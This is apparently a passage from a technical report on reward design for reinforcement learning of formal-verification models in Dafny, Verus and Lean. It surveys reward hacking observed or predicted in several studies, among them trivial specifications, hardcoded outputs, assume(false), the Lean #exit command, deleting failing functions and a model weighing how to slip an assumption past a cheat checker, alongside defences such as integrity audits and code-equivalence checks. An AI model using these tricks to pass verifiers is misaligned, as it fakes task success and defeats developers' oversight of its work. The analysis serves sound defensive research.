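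The partial reward grew faster than the full reward during these runs. In the training outputs they inspected, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues often found a program, presented as a "draft" answer, that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The table gives the percentage of programs that fully solved their problem after training, on 105 held-out contest problems and on a separate benchmark adapted from LiveCodeBench.

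| Training run | Held-out contest problems | LiveCodeBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Without partial credit | 24.76 | 23.00 |
| With partial credit, run 1 | 13.33 | 18.57 |
| With partial credit, run 2 | 15.62 | 20.16 |

The gap on the contest problems is large, though it rests on only one run without partial credit. The gap on LiveCodeBench is less convincing. Two other runs without partial credit, with the same group size and sampling temperature, scored 19.87 and 21.58, so the better of the partial-credit runs falls within the range of scores without partial credit. The model still learned with partial credit, since it had scored 11 on LiveCodeBench before any training.

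Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples included in some prompts. The models learned to write the answers to those tests directly into their programs. The final version of the system gives no partial credit.

Training turned out not to need such credit, even in a language the model hardly knew. In Fortran, the untrained model solved the training problems only 0.09% of the time. If that rate had been the same for every problem, only about one in 35 groups of 32 attempts would have contained a success. Rewards were zero for the first several steps, but a small amount of success on easier problems was enough to get training started. The prompts included advice on common Fortran mistakes, and the model eventually rose from zero to about 15% on the LiveCodeBench problems.

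### When the model writes the specification

In both of these studies, the developers defined success with a specification or a set of tests. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) instead asked the model to write the specification for a finished Dafny program, together with any loop invariants needed to prove it. They first fine-tuned Qwen models of several sizes on 3,000 examples, then trained them with GRPO on another 4,500. Their first reward had one part for output that compiled and another for output that verified.

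In this task, "verified" means only that the specification is true of the program, and a true specification may still say almost nothing. For the `Find` method from earlier in this report, a model could write a single postcondition requiring `pos` to be less than the length of the array. This postcondition is true but leaves open whether the method finds anything.

The models learned to write specifications that left out clauses Dafny might fail to prove and added ones that were certain to pass. One set of postconditions included the claims that 500 is at most 5,000 and that the string "abc" equals itself. Another ended a condition with "or true", which makes the whole condition true whatever comes before it.

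Yan and colleagues then added what they call a subset reward, for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. A stronger specification accepts at least as many inputs and promises at least as much about the output. If *R* stands for the reference and *G* for the generated specification, Dafny has to prove that

$$R_{\text{pre}} \Rightarrow G_{\text{pre}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{pre}} \Rightarrow (G_{\text{post}} \Rightarrow R_{\text{post}})$$

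The left-hand condition prevents the model from making verification easier by excluding inputs. The precondition `false`, for example, would allow no inputs, so any postcondition would hold. The right-hand condition requires the new postconditions to imply the old ones. The table gives results on 512 held-out programs, as percentages.

| Model and training | Compiles | Verifies | At least as strong as the reference |
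|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, fine-tuned only | 80.1 | 33.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.5B, verification reward | 99.2 | 92.8 | 20.7 |
| 0.5B, subset reward added | 96.3 | 65.8 | 30.1 |
| 3B, fine-tuned only | 88.7 | 48.0 | 26.6 |
| 3B, verification reward | 98.8 | 85.2 | 30.7 |
| 3B, subset reward added | 97.7 | 75.0 | 44.7 |
| 14B, fine-tuned only | 94.3 | 62.9 | 34.2 |
| 14B, verification reward | 99.4 | 92.6 | 37.3 |
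| 14B, subset reward added | 99.0 | 85.9 | 55.3 |

With the verification reward, the smallest model's verification rate rose by 59 percentage points, but its rate of strong specifications rose by less than 3. Larger models showed the same pattern. The subset reward lowered the verification rate but produced many more useful specifications.

The subset reward also let models write specifications that went beyond the reference. One program searched a grid for a princess, and the reference specification required the grid to contain one. The model trained with the subset reward wrote a specification that also covered grids without a princess. The model rewarded only for verification wrote one that guaranteed little more than that the returned coordinates were within a certain range.

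Yan and colleagues later examined 115 failures from a 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. They judged 60 of the specifications too weak, 51 impossible for Dafny to verify, and only 4 trivial. The subset reward had largely removed the most obvious exploit, which was writing trivial specifications, but the model still had difficulty writing specifications that were both strong and provable.

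### Which exploits need partial credit

These studies show that a model can sometimes collect a pass-or-fail reward without doing the job, although developers often choose this kind of reward believing this to be impossible. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that training on a verifier's verdict also reinforces "accepted errors", which are answers that the verifier accepts but that fail the intended task. The table lists the exploits described above and what each would earn with and without partial credit.

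| Exploit | Source | With partial credit | Pass-or-fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template that compiles but does not verify | Tan | 0.1 | 0 |
| Program that prints a fixed string | Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues | 0.2 | 0 |
| Constant that satisfies a weak postcondition | Tan | 1 | 1 |
| Call to a helper function that contains the answer | Tan | 1 | 1 |
| True but nearly empty specification | Yan and colleagues | Full credit for verifying | 1 |

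Removing partial credit would have stopped the templates and the dummy programs, but not the weak specifications or leaked helper functions. These probably did more to inflate Tan's headline result, since partial credit made up so little of the 0.581. The empty specifications in *Re:Form* also came from the part of the reward for full verification, not the part for compiling.

An integrity audit would not catch Tan's examples either, since the one-line answer to Cowbell Packing keeps the given specification and assumes nothing. So an audit that freezes the specification, which a later section describes, helps only if the frozen specification is a good one. (A later section covers unchecked assumptions in systems that train on their own output.)

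A pass-or-fail reward is therefore only as reliable as the specification behind it. It works well if someone other than the model has written the specification and the specification requires everything that matters. Filtering the tasks brings a training set closer to meeting these conditions, but it also removes easy successes, and therefore many of the groups that contain both a success and a failure. Tan makes this point about the filtered run, where the reward became more reliable but harder to learn from.

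When the model writes the specification, the developer needs some measure of how much the specification requires of the code, in addition to a pass-or-fail reward for verification.

### Grading a specification by the wrong answers it rejects

The subset reward measures a specification's strength, but only as pass or fail. A specification that falls just short of the reference earns no more for strength than an empty one, and strengthening a specification that already passes earns nothing extra. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced this reward with a graded measure based on how many wrong outputs a specification rules out.

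Huang and colleagues prepare the tests before training. A language model suggests inputs for a program, and the system runs the program on them to get the true outputs. The model then suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might allow. Because the programs are deterministic, they can never produce these wrong outputs, so a precise specification should reject them all. Building about 58,000 tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250.

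One of their examples is a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification in the table below allows only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one allows any array and also requires the result to be one of the elements if the array is not empty.

| Array | True output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
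|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The weak specification's precondition excludes the empty array, so the specification accepts any output for that input, including the wrong answer. It rejects one in four wrong outputs, while the stronger specification rejects three in four.

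The full reward has four stages. Output earns 0.05 if the system can extract a Dafny program from it, another 0.15 if the program compiles, and another 0.30 if it verifies. The last 0.50 is multiplied by the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. If both specifications in the example verify, the weak one earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. If a subset reward used the weak specification as the reference, both would earn full marks.

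Huang and colleagues give no reward to an answer that changes the program, adds an `assume` statement, or uses a trivial specification such as the postcondition `true` or the precondition `false`. Without the rule against trivial specifications, such an answer would earn 0.50 for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiled but could not be proved would earn 0.20.

### What the graded measure gained

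Huang and colleagues compared their reward with a version that replaced the last stage with an all-or-nothing reward for being at least as strong as the reference. Training with both rewards started from the fine-tuned *Re:Form* models. The table shows single-attempt results, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter model on 232 programs from a harder benchmark not used in training.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | All-or-nothing strength reward | Graded strength reward |
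|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies | 5.4 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18.2 | 17.6 | 24.3 |
| At least as strong as the reference | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

The most persuasive result, in the last row, is that the model with the graded reward did better on the measure that the other model trained on. The proportion of wrong outputs rejected is a less independent measure, because the same method generated the tests for training and evaluation, although for different programs. It also appears to count specifications that do not verify, since the average exceeds the 10.4% that verified, which would be impossible if the rest had scored zero. Some rejections therefore come from specifications that Dafny could not prove and that may be false.

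The two rewards led to different specifications for `findItem`, a method that checks whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires only that if the method reports a match, one exists. It doesn't cover the case where the method reports no match, so it rejects only 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward added that the method must report a match if the first item has the right name. The resulting specification rejected 5 of the 8 and earned full credit because it was already stronger than the reference. The model trained with the graded reward required the method to report a match exactly when one exists anywhere in the list, which rejected all 8.

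Better specifications can also make more programs verify. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's specification, not its code. If that specification is too weak, Dafny cannot prove some true properties of the caller. Huang and colleagues say this is why their reward improved the verification rate as well as the strength of the specifications. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the strength reward lowered both.

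Removing the reward for verification, and no longer requiring verification before the strength reward, raised the proportion of wrong outputs rejected from 22.2% to 29.4%. But the model verified fewer programs than the 1.7% it had verified before reinforcement learning. Without the verification requirement, a specification can score well by being too strong. The postcondition `false`, for example, rejects every wrong output but also every right one. The strength reward is therefore useful only for specifications that Dafny has already shown to be true.

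### How a model could exploit the graded measure

Even with that requirement, a model may do better by settling for a weak specification. In the maximum example, the weak specification earns 0.625 if it is sure to verify. A complete specification earns 1 if it verifies and 0.20 if it only compiles. Trying for the complete one is worthwhile only if

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.20 > 0.625$$

which requires a success rate above 53%. A specification that rejects no wrong outputs but avoids the ban on trivial ones earns 0.50, and the complete specification then needs a success rate above 37.5%. How easily a model could avoid the ban depends on how well it recognises disguised cases, such as the conditions ending in "or true" that appeared in *Re:Form*.

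The tests are another weak point, because each training program has only about 12 on average. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can reject every wrong output in the tests and still accept others. The model never sees the tests, but over many rounds of training it could learn what they tend to look like. Tests often include special cases such as an empty array, and claims about these are usually easy to prove because no loop has to run. A model could collect part of the reward with a few such claims, without covering the general case. To make this harder, Huang and colleagues ask a language model to look for weaknesses that the existing tests miss and generate more tests to target them.

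The measure also treats the program as the standard of correctness. If the program has a bug, a specification that describes the buggy behaviour exactly gets full marks. Even for a correct program, the reward can favour too much detail. The specification of `Find` allows the method to return any position that holds the target, but the code always returns the first one. If the array is [7, 7] and the target is 7, the code returns 0, so a test could include 1 as a wrong output. The specification accepts 1 and would lose marks, although it may be exactly what its author intended. A model could regain those marks by requiring the first match in the specification, but this would prevent anyone from later replacing the code with a faster search that returns a different match.

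The tests also have to run as ordinary code, which excludes some specifications, such as those that make claims about infinitely many values. Huang and colleagues considered using Dafny's verifier to check each wrong output instead, but this took eight times as long on average across ten programs. They also found that Dafny's error count was too unstable to use as a grade, because a single failed proof obligation can produce several error messages.

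## Credit for fewer errors or more verified functions

A staged reward gives the same small credit to every program that compiles but doesn't verify, whether it lacks one invariant or has an empty body. The verifier's output provides a way to tell these programs apart. Verus, a verifier for Rust, ends each run with a summary line such as "5 verified, 2 errors". More verified functions and fewer errors look like progress, and reading these numbers takes no extra work.

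In the best-documented uses of such counts, they guide a search for a proof, without any training. A misleading score in a search wastes computing time on poor candidates. In training, it would also teach the model to produce more of them.

### The AlphaVerus score

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, used an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to translate Dafny programs into Verus. The model writes 256 candidate translations of each program. If none verifies, the system takes those with valid syntax and asks the model to repair them with the help of the error messages. The repairs form a tree, in which each branch is a revised program, and every program in the tree gets the score

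$$s = \frac{n_{\text{ver}} - \alpha\, n_{\text{err}} - \beta\, n_{\text{warn}}}{n_{\text{ver}} + n_{\text{unver}}}$$

The score is the number of verified functions, minus weighted counts of errors and warnings, divided by the total number of functions. The search spends more of its budget on programs with higher scores and stops when one verifies. The score was never a training reward, and the model's weights did not change.

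Aggarwal and colleagues give an example in which Verus verifies two functions and fails on a third, with one counted error and no warnings. If the error weight α is 0.5, the score is (2 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5. They actually used a weight of 0.1, which gives 0.63.

The score helped a little. On 85 functions from a Verus version of HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, the system solved 23 by sampling alone and 28 with the tree search. It solved 25 when it repaired candidates over several rounds without using the score to choose among them. Best-first search, which always continues from the highest-scoring program, solved 24, so following the score more strictly was no better than ignoring it. Differences of a few functions could easily be chance.

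### Deleting the function that fails

If the model deletes the third function, the two that remain are both verified, and the score rises from 0.5 to 2/2 = 1, the maximum. The error weight makes no difference because no errors are left. The table compares this edit with others under three measures.

| Submission | AlphaVerus score (α = 0.5) | Errors | Functions verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third function fails with one error | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
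| Third function deleted | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third function still fails, seven trivial functions added | 0.85 | 1 | 9 |
| Empty file | Undefined (0/0) | 0 | 0 |
| All three functions proved | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If the reward depends only on the number of errors, an empty file scores as high as a complete proof, since neither has errors. If it depends on the number of verified functions, deleting code earns no reward, but a file padded with trivial functions scores higher than the complete proof.

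Deleting a function stops the program from compiling if another function still calls it. But the function that nothing else calls is often the main one the task is about.

A pass-or-fail reward has the same weakness if the developer checks only the verdict, since Verus accepts the file with two functions. But the counts make the exploit easier to find. With α at 0.5, a file with two verified functions and three that fail with one error each scores 0.1. Deleting the failing functions one at a time raises the score to 0.25, then 0.5, then 1. With a pass-or-fail reward, the first two deletions don't change the reward, so a model would have to make all three before training could reinforce any of them.

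No published training run appears to show a model learning to delete whole failing functions for this kind of reward, so the exploit is still a prediction. The closest case in training is Tan's Dafny model, which often replaced failing code with an empty or nearly empty body. That model was rewarded for code that compiled, and it left the method itself in the file.

Agents show similar habits even without a reward for fewer errors or warnings. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a large formalisation of statistical theory in Lean, reports that the agent by default abandoned a proof when faced with many errors. Telling it to fix errors one by one brought the project's largest qualitative improvement. When asked to clear warnings about unused variables, Claude Opus 4.5 strongly preferred to add an underscore before the name, which silences the warning. The variable may be an assumption that the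 theorem never needed, and the underscore hides this. A score that subtracts points for warnings would reward the same edit.

A model can also hide a failing proof without deleting any text. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists the command `#exit` as a Lean cheat. The command tells Lean to stop processing the file, so anything below it produces no errors, including the theorem the model was supposed to prove.

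### When progress raises the error count

An honest proof attempt can also get a worse score as it gets closer to success. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when a repair system fixed the same program's errors in different orders. One program adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop. Verus initially reported five verified items and one error, which covered both a loop invariant that might not hold and an addition that might overflow.

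By default, the system repaired the overflow first. The summary stayed at five verified and one error through all five rounds, and the program never verified. Repairing the invariant first led to a complete proof in five rounds, but after two of them the summary was five verified and two errors, so an error count would have favoured the failed path at that point. The verified count was also misleading, because a branch that reached six verified and three errors never led to a proof, while the branch with five verified and two errors did.

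One reason is that a verifier may not look for some errors until others are gone. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoVerus*, describe a system that uses GPT-4o to add proof annotations to finished Rust code. They explain that once Verus finds a possible overflow or out-of-bounds access in an expression, it stops trying to prove any property involving that expression. Fixing the first problem can therefore expose several more. Similarly, in their Fibonacci example, Verus first reported one error, a wrong invariant. After the system correctly removed that invariant, Verus reported two new errors.

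The number of messages also doesn't reliably indicate the number of problems. Huang and colleagues found that one failed obligation in Dafny can produce several messages. The mismatch is reversed in the AlphaVerus example, where Verus prints two messages, one about an invariant and one about an overflow, but the formula counts one error.

Counts of unfinished proofs behave much the same way in Lean. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) follows an agent through a long mathematical formalisation. The number of `sorry` placeholders rose and fell repeatedly as the agent added intermediate claims, proved some, and divided the proof differently. After the number reached zero, the project continued with a week of expert review and two weeks of corrections.

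An error count may not fall at all until the proof is complete. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) built thousands of Verus tasks in which the model must fill in one empty proof. Each task produces exactly one error if the proof is left empty. Any unfinished proof must also produce at least one, so a reward for fewer errors could never favour a serious partial attempt over an empty proof.

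A measure based on how a proof fails may work better. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still ranks many repairs by how much Verus verifies. For invariant errors, though, it generates counterexamples, which are specific variable values that make the invariant fail, and counts how many of these a repair eliminates. In a test on proofs with one faulty invariant, 64% of the repairs that eliminated at least one counterexample verified, compared with 39% of those that eliminated none.

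### Hidden errors, split functions and repeated rewards

Verus, like Dafny, attempts no proof until the program compiles, so a syntax error hides every proof error. One missing bracket reduces the count to zero if the developer counts only failed proofs, and can replace a dozen errors with one if the developer counts all errors. The tool is known to behave this way, but that a model would use this to gain reward is a prediction. Developers already guard against it. Jiang and colleagues record −1 for both counts when a program does not compile. Ma and colleagues set the proof score of such a program to 0, because with no reported failures it would otherwise get full marks.

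Splitting a function is another predicted exploit. Yang and colleagues note in *AutoVerus* that Verus counts each loop as a separate function, so a verified function with two loops adds three to the total. A model could raise the count by turning one loop into two or by moving a few lines into a helper function, without proving anything more about the program.

If a model can revise its program over several turns and earns a point for every error it removes, it can also gain points by adding three errors in one turn, removing them in the next, and repeating. The agent on the bicycle exploited its reward in the same way by riding in circles. Subtracting a point for every added error brings the total for each cycle to zero, for the same reason as in potential-based shaping, but the model can still earn points by deleting a failing function.

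It is also only a prediction that proof training would teach a model to add and remove errors in this way. Ma and colleagues warn of something similar, which is their reason for rewarding whole episodes instead of individual turns. If each turn earns credit, an unproductive extra turn is worth slightly more than nothing, so the model learns to pad its episodes.

### How unchecked assumptions spread in AlphaVerus

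AlphaVerus does not train its model, but it adds the model's verified translations to a pool and gives the model a random selection of them as examples in later rounds. A bad translation that gets into the pool can therefore lead the model to produce more like it.

Aggarwal and colleagues use three filters to keep such translations out. One searches the text for known tricks. Another uses a language model to check whether the translation matches the original program. The last has a model try to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array, and rejects the specification if the model succeeds. By the end of the full run, the system had collected 247 translated programs and 579 examples of trivial programs that passed.

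They then ran the system on 100 programs without the filters. At first, one translation contained the statement `assume(false)`, which makes Verus treat a contradiction as true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Verus then accepts any program. The model soon used the statement in all its translations. The apparent success rate was high, but the number of correct translations levelled off. After they banned the statement, the model switched to trivial specifications and rarer debugging features, including one that permits infinite loops.

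The `assume(false)` statement spread because the system reused whatever the verifier accepted, not because of the scoring formula. A program containing the statement verifies outright, so it would also earn full reward under pass-or-fail scoring, and training on that reward would reinforce the statement too.

### Checking that the code has not changed

AutoVerus ranks candidates by the number of functions verified and breaks ties by the number of errors. By these counts alone, deleting a failing function would improve a candidate's rank, but AutoVerus compares only programs with the same executable code. Yang and colleagues wrote a tool called Lynette to enforce this.

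Lynette parses the original program and the model's version into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code. It removes everything that exists only for the proof and checks that the remaining trees are identical. It also compares the preconditions and postconditions, and looks for `assume` and the similar statement `admit`. A model that deletes or rewrites a function fails the check.

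In the main evaluation, Lynette rejected 326 of the models' 2,637 candidates (12.4%) for changing the code. One original loop sets a sum to zero at the first array element and adds every later element. GPT-4 tended to simplify this by setting the sum to zero before the loop and adding every element. For the array [5, 1, 2], the original gives 3 and the simplified version gives 8.

Counts of errors and verified functions were useful when the code was held fixed. AutoVerus proved 100 benchmark tasks in its first two phases when it used these counts to choose the best candidate. It proved 88 of them when Yang and colleagues had the language model choose instead.

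Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) built a similar guard for Dafny in *DafnyPro*. The guard uses Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations from the model's program and requires the result to be identical to the original. In one of their examples, a model had changed a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a` instead of only adding annotations. They argue that looser checks in earlier work missed such changes, which inflated the results.

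Both systems also delete annotations on purpose. DafnyPro removes invariants that Dafny cannot prove and tries again, which raised its results on the DafnyBench benchmark by about 3%. AutoVerus removes an invariant or assertion after several failed attempts to repair it. This is legitimate because these annotations only help the verifier find a proof, and Dafny or Verus must still prove the original postconditions without them. Removing a useless hint and removing the code the model was meant to verify can both lower the error count, so the guard has to distinguish between them.

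These comparisons require a finished program, so they do not work when the model also has to write the code. Lynette also allows new lemmas, since lemmas are not executable code. AutoVerus needs such lemmas, and its Fibonacci proof relied on one that the model had added. But a model could also add trivial lemmas to raise the number of verified functions, though this exploit is a prediction.

Searching for forbidden statements catches only those on the list. Lynette is still in use, but Strelbytska and colleagues extended it to catch more kinds of cheating. *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark of concurrent programs, extended it to handle new forms of proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) lets agents run a cheat checker themselves and tells them to fix any illegal changes before finishing. This helps an honest agent, but it could also help a model find changes that the checker misses. In one episode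 from Ma and colleagues, a model lost reward for an unchecked assumption, then discussed whether a differently phrased one would get past the check.

### Requiring a list of functions

When the model writes the code itself, the developer can still list the functions that must be in the file. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) does this in Lean, accepting a submission only if every required declaration is present, the file builds, and the file contains no `sorry` or known cheat.

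If the list is used only to hold the number of functions constant in the AlphaVerus formula, deleting a failing function can still raise the score. In the three-function example, deletion removes the error and raises the score from 0.5 to 2/3, or about 0.67. Counting a missing function as one error brings the score back to 0.5. But if the third function had three errors, keeping it would give (2 − 1.5)/3, or about 0.17, and deleting it would still give 0.5. The developer has to either penalize a missing function at least as much as the worst failing one or reject any file that lacks a listed function.

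A list of names also doesn't specify what the functions must do. A model could keep a function's name, remove its postconditions and leave an empty body that verifies. This is specification hacking, and to prevent it, the list must include each function's full specification. Ma and colleagues check the specifications, and 10% to 45% of submissions failed their audit at the start of training, depending on the model's size.

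Another option is to accept only part of the model's file. Strelbytska and colleagues take only the body of the proof and insert it into the original task. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified software in Lean, keeps only the text inside marked slots and restores everything else, so an agent cannot delete a required function or weaken its specification. However, text inside a slot can still affect the rest of the project. For example, an agent can define a false ordering for decimal numbers and give it a higher priority than Lean's own. Lean then uses the false ordering everywhere, including in specifications that the agent never edited. *Vero* therefore also inspects the declarations that agents add.

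Counting verified functions is a coarse measure of progress, even when a model cannot change the list or the specifications. A function with nine of its ten proof obligations proved adds nothing to the count, just like a function with none proved. Counting proved obligations would distinguish the two, provided the developer fixes the number of obligations before the attempt.

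## Credit for proof obligations counted from a fixed list

Tan lists "fewer remaining obligations" among the rewards that developers could take from Dafny and Verus. But if the obligations come from the program the model submits, the model can shorten the list by writing less or pad it with claims that are easy to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore count the obligations before an attempt begins and score every attempt at a task against the same list.

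The models trained on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program with its specification and has to restore the missing proof annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and has to write the code and the annotations. The programs come from DafnyBench and from SWE-Proof, a benchmark of real changes to Python projects, modeled in the Python verifier Nagini. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, run its program or submit it. It can submit several times, and the best score counts for the episode.

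### Calculating the obligation ratio

To make the list, the system runs the verifier on the program the task supplies and records which obligations remain unproved. The supplied program is the specification with the code removed for code generation, and the correct code without its annotations for annotation repair. The system has the verifier check each obligation separately. Dafny's documentation explains that each one can then succeed, fail or time out without affecting the others.

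Each obligation belongs to one of five categories, and each category has a weight that depends on the task.

| Category | What the verifier must prove | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | The guarantees hold when a method returns | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Preconditions | Each call meets the called method's requirements | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety | No index is out of range, no division is by zero, and so on | 0.50 | 0.25 |
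| Invariants | Each loop invariant holds on entry and after every pass | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Termination | Loops and recursive calls come to an end | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose the list has $N_c$ obligations in category *c*, and the verifier reports $e_c$ failures of that kind in the submitted program. The credit for the category is

$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\; N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

The maximum prevents negative credit, since a program can produce more failures than the list has entries. For example, the same postcondition can fail at several return statements. The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these credits over the categories that appear on the list:

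$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, r_c}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

The logged attempts at the method that decides whether a key occurs exactly once in an array show how this works. Their scores fit a list with one postcondition and two loop invariants. The first attempt left the postcondition and one of the invariants unproved, so it scored

$$\Omega = \frac{0.5 \times 0 + 1.0 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 1.0} = 0.33$$

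The second attempt proved both invariants but not the postcondition, which raised the ratio to 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. The third attempt raised it to 1, but Dafny still rejected the program because of an assertion the model had added. The fourth attempt verified. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the first three attempts would all have scored 0.

### What the fixed list prevents

Suppose a model proves one of a program's two postconditions. If the developer counted obligations in the submitted program, the model could raise the share proved from 1 in 2 to 9 in 10 by adding eight trivial claims, such as the loop invariant `true`. With a fixed list, the trivial claims earn no credit and the share stays at 1 in 2. Deleting a difficult invariant doesn't help either if it is on the list, because the model still has to prove it.

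Deleting an entire method is harder to prevent, because the formula subtracts reported failures and a verifier reports none for a missing method. In one logged episode, a model submitted a nearly empty file and Dafny accepted it. The obligation ratio was 0.4, and the score fell to −0.6 only because the integrity audit found that the specification was missing. Scoring from a fixed list therefore also requires an audit to check that every listed item is still in the program.

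Code that does not compile also produces no reported proof failures, so Ma and colleagues set its ratio to 0 instead of 1. Judging by the logs, their system did not always detect such code. In one episode, Dafny twice rejected a submission with the message "invalid SetDisplayExpr", apparently a syntax error, but the submission still scored 1. This did not change the episode's reward, because an earlier submission had already scored 1.

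Good work can also score too low if the initial count of obligations is wrong. In a sorting task, a model submitted an essentially correct program five times. Ma and colleagues report that every submission scored 0, even though only one loop invariant was still unproved and the task's main requirements were postconditions. The supplied program had a stray `return s;` and a closing brace after the placeholder for the missing code. Dafny probably couldn't parse it, which may have made the count wrong.

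### Weights for cheap and expensive obligations

Some obligations are much easier to prove than others. A program that does almost nothing is usually safe and terminates, but proving that a program returns the right answer can take most of the effort. Ma and colleagues found that when all obligations had equal weight, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition scored about as well as one with a proof of the postcondition for a simple case. GRPO could then reinforce the worse attempt.

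The next table shows this for two invented attempts at a code generation task with obligations in four categories. Attempt A proves everything except the postconditions. Attempt B proves half of the postconditions but fails to prove termination.

| | Postconditions | Preconditions | Safety | Termination | Equal weights | Actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
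| Attempt B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The actual weights rank attempt B first. In annotation repair, where the code is already correct, a postcondition fails because an invariant is missing or wrong, so invariants have the largest weight.

Attempt A still earns 0.56 without proving anything about the method's result. If the other attempts in its group score lower, GRPO will reinforce it. Easy and hard obligations in the same category also get the same weight.

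### Hidden probes from a reference proof

A specification usually does not mention the intermediate facts that a proof needs. If `Find` came without its loop invariants, the annotation repair list would contain only the postcondition about negative answers. Every failed attempt would then score 0, as it would with a pass-or-fail reward.

Ma and colleagues extend the list with probes that are hidden from the model. They insert each annotation from a reference proof, such as a loop invariant, at the same point in the model's program. The verifier must then prove it from the model's own annotations.

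Adding a reference invariant to the loop as another invariant does not work, because Dafny would then use that invariant as an assumption when proving it. When Dafny checks that an invariant still holds after a pass, it assumes that all the loop's invariants, including that one, held before the pass.

Suppose a model repairs `Find` with only the invariant `true`. If the system adds both reference invariants to the loop, Dafny can prove them. At the start, no element before `pos` equals the target, because there are no elements before position 0. If this is true at the start of a pass, and the method does not return during that pass, it is also true for the next position. The system has completed the proof itself, so the model's useless annotation appears to pass every probe. The added invariants also help Dafny prove the postcondition, which changes the rest of the score.

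Ma and colleagues instead insert each probe as an assertion at the start of the loop, where Dafny can use only the model's invariants to prove it. The invariant `true` does not rule out an earlier match, so the probe about elements already searched fails. The probes also have to be kept separate from each other, because Dafny treats an assertion as true in the code that follows it, and a failed probe could help a later one pass.

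They tested both methods on programs whose only annotations were trivial invariants. These programs passed most of the probes when the probes were loop invariants, but the pass rate fell to about a third of that with separate assertions. The pass rate of real attempts rose during training instead of starting near the maximum.

Some reference annotations follow from the code and specification alone, so a model could pass those probes without doing anything. Ma and colleagues therefore remove any probe that the verifier can prove in the program as supplied. On DafnyBench, this removes about two thirds of the probes and leaves most annotation repair tasks with none. The reward for those tasks depends only on the specification's obligations and on whether the program verifies. This may help explain why the graded reward gained little over a pass-or-fail reward on annotation repair (discussed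 in a later section).

The probes also give more credit to proofs that resemble the reference. In the exactly-once example, a valid proof that established neither probe would have an obligation ratio of 0.33 instead of 1. With the large bonus for verifying, its total would be 2.33 instead of 3. If the other seven attempts in its group scored 3, GRPO would give this correct proof an advantage of −2.65 and make the model less likely to produce it. Code generation has no probes, so every verified program with an intact specification earns the full 3 points.

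### Penalties and the completion bonus

The full score for a submission is

$$s = \Omega - 1.0\,[\text{specification altered}] - 3.0\,[\text{proof assumed}] + 2.0\,[\text{verified and audit passed}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. An episode with no submission receives −1.5. Submitting an unchanged program again costs 0.25, as does a turn without a valid action, and a cap limits the total of these small penalties. Leaving those aside, the possible outcomes rank as follows.

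| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof assumed instead of completed | −2 or lower |

The completion bonus creates the gap between 1 and 2. Keeping the best submission also reduces the incentive to stop at a partial proof. A model can submit the partial proof first and use its remaining turns to try for the full one, and a failed attempt doesn't lower its reward.

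The same rule weakens the penalties, which affect training only when the episode contains no better submission. The model that submitted a nearly empty file verified the program properly on its next turn, and the episode earned 3 despite the earlier −0.6. If this happened in training, GRPO would reinforce the empty file along with the successful repair, because it gives every token in an episode the same advantage.

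Ma and colleagues used a similar score when the model also had to fix the Python project. The score is the share of previously failing target tests that now pass, minus the share of previously passing tests that the edit broke. The tests and their initial results are fixed in advance, so an edit that changes nothing scores 0. A complete fix earns a bonus of 3, compared with 2 for a verified program. The untrained model could already verify most of the programs, so with equal bonuses the reward differences within each group would have come mainly from verification, and GRPO would have put little weight on the repairs.

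### The integrity audit

One of the audit's two parts extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. It compares the content of each clause and ignores formatting, comments and the order of independent clauses. A submission fails if it weakens a postcondition, adds a precondition or omits a clause. The model may add assertions inside a method, since these are part of the proof.

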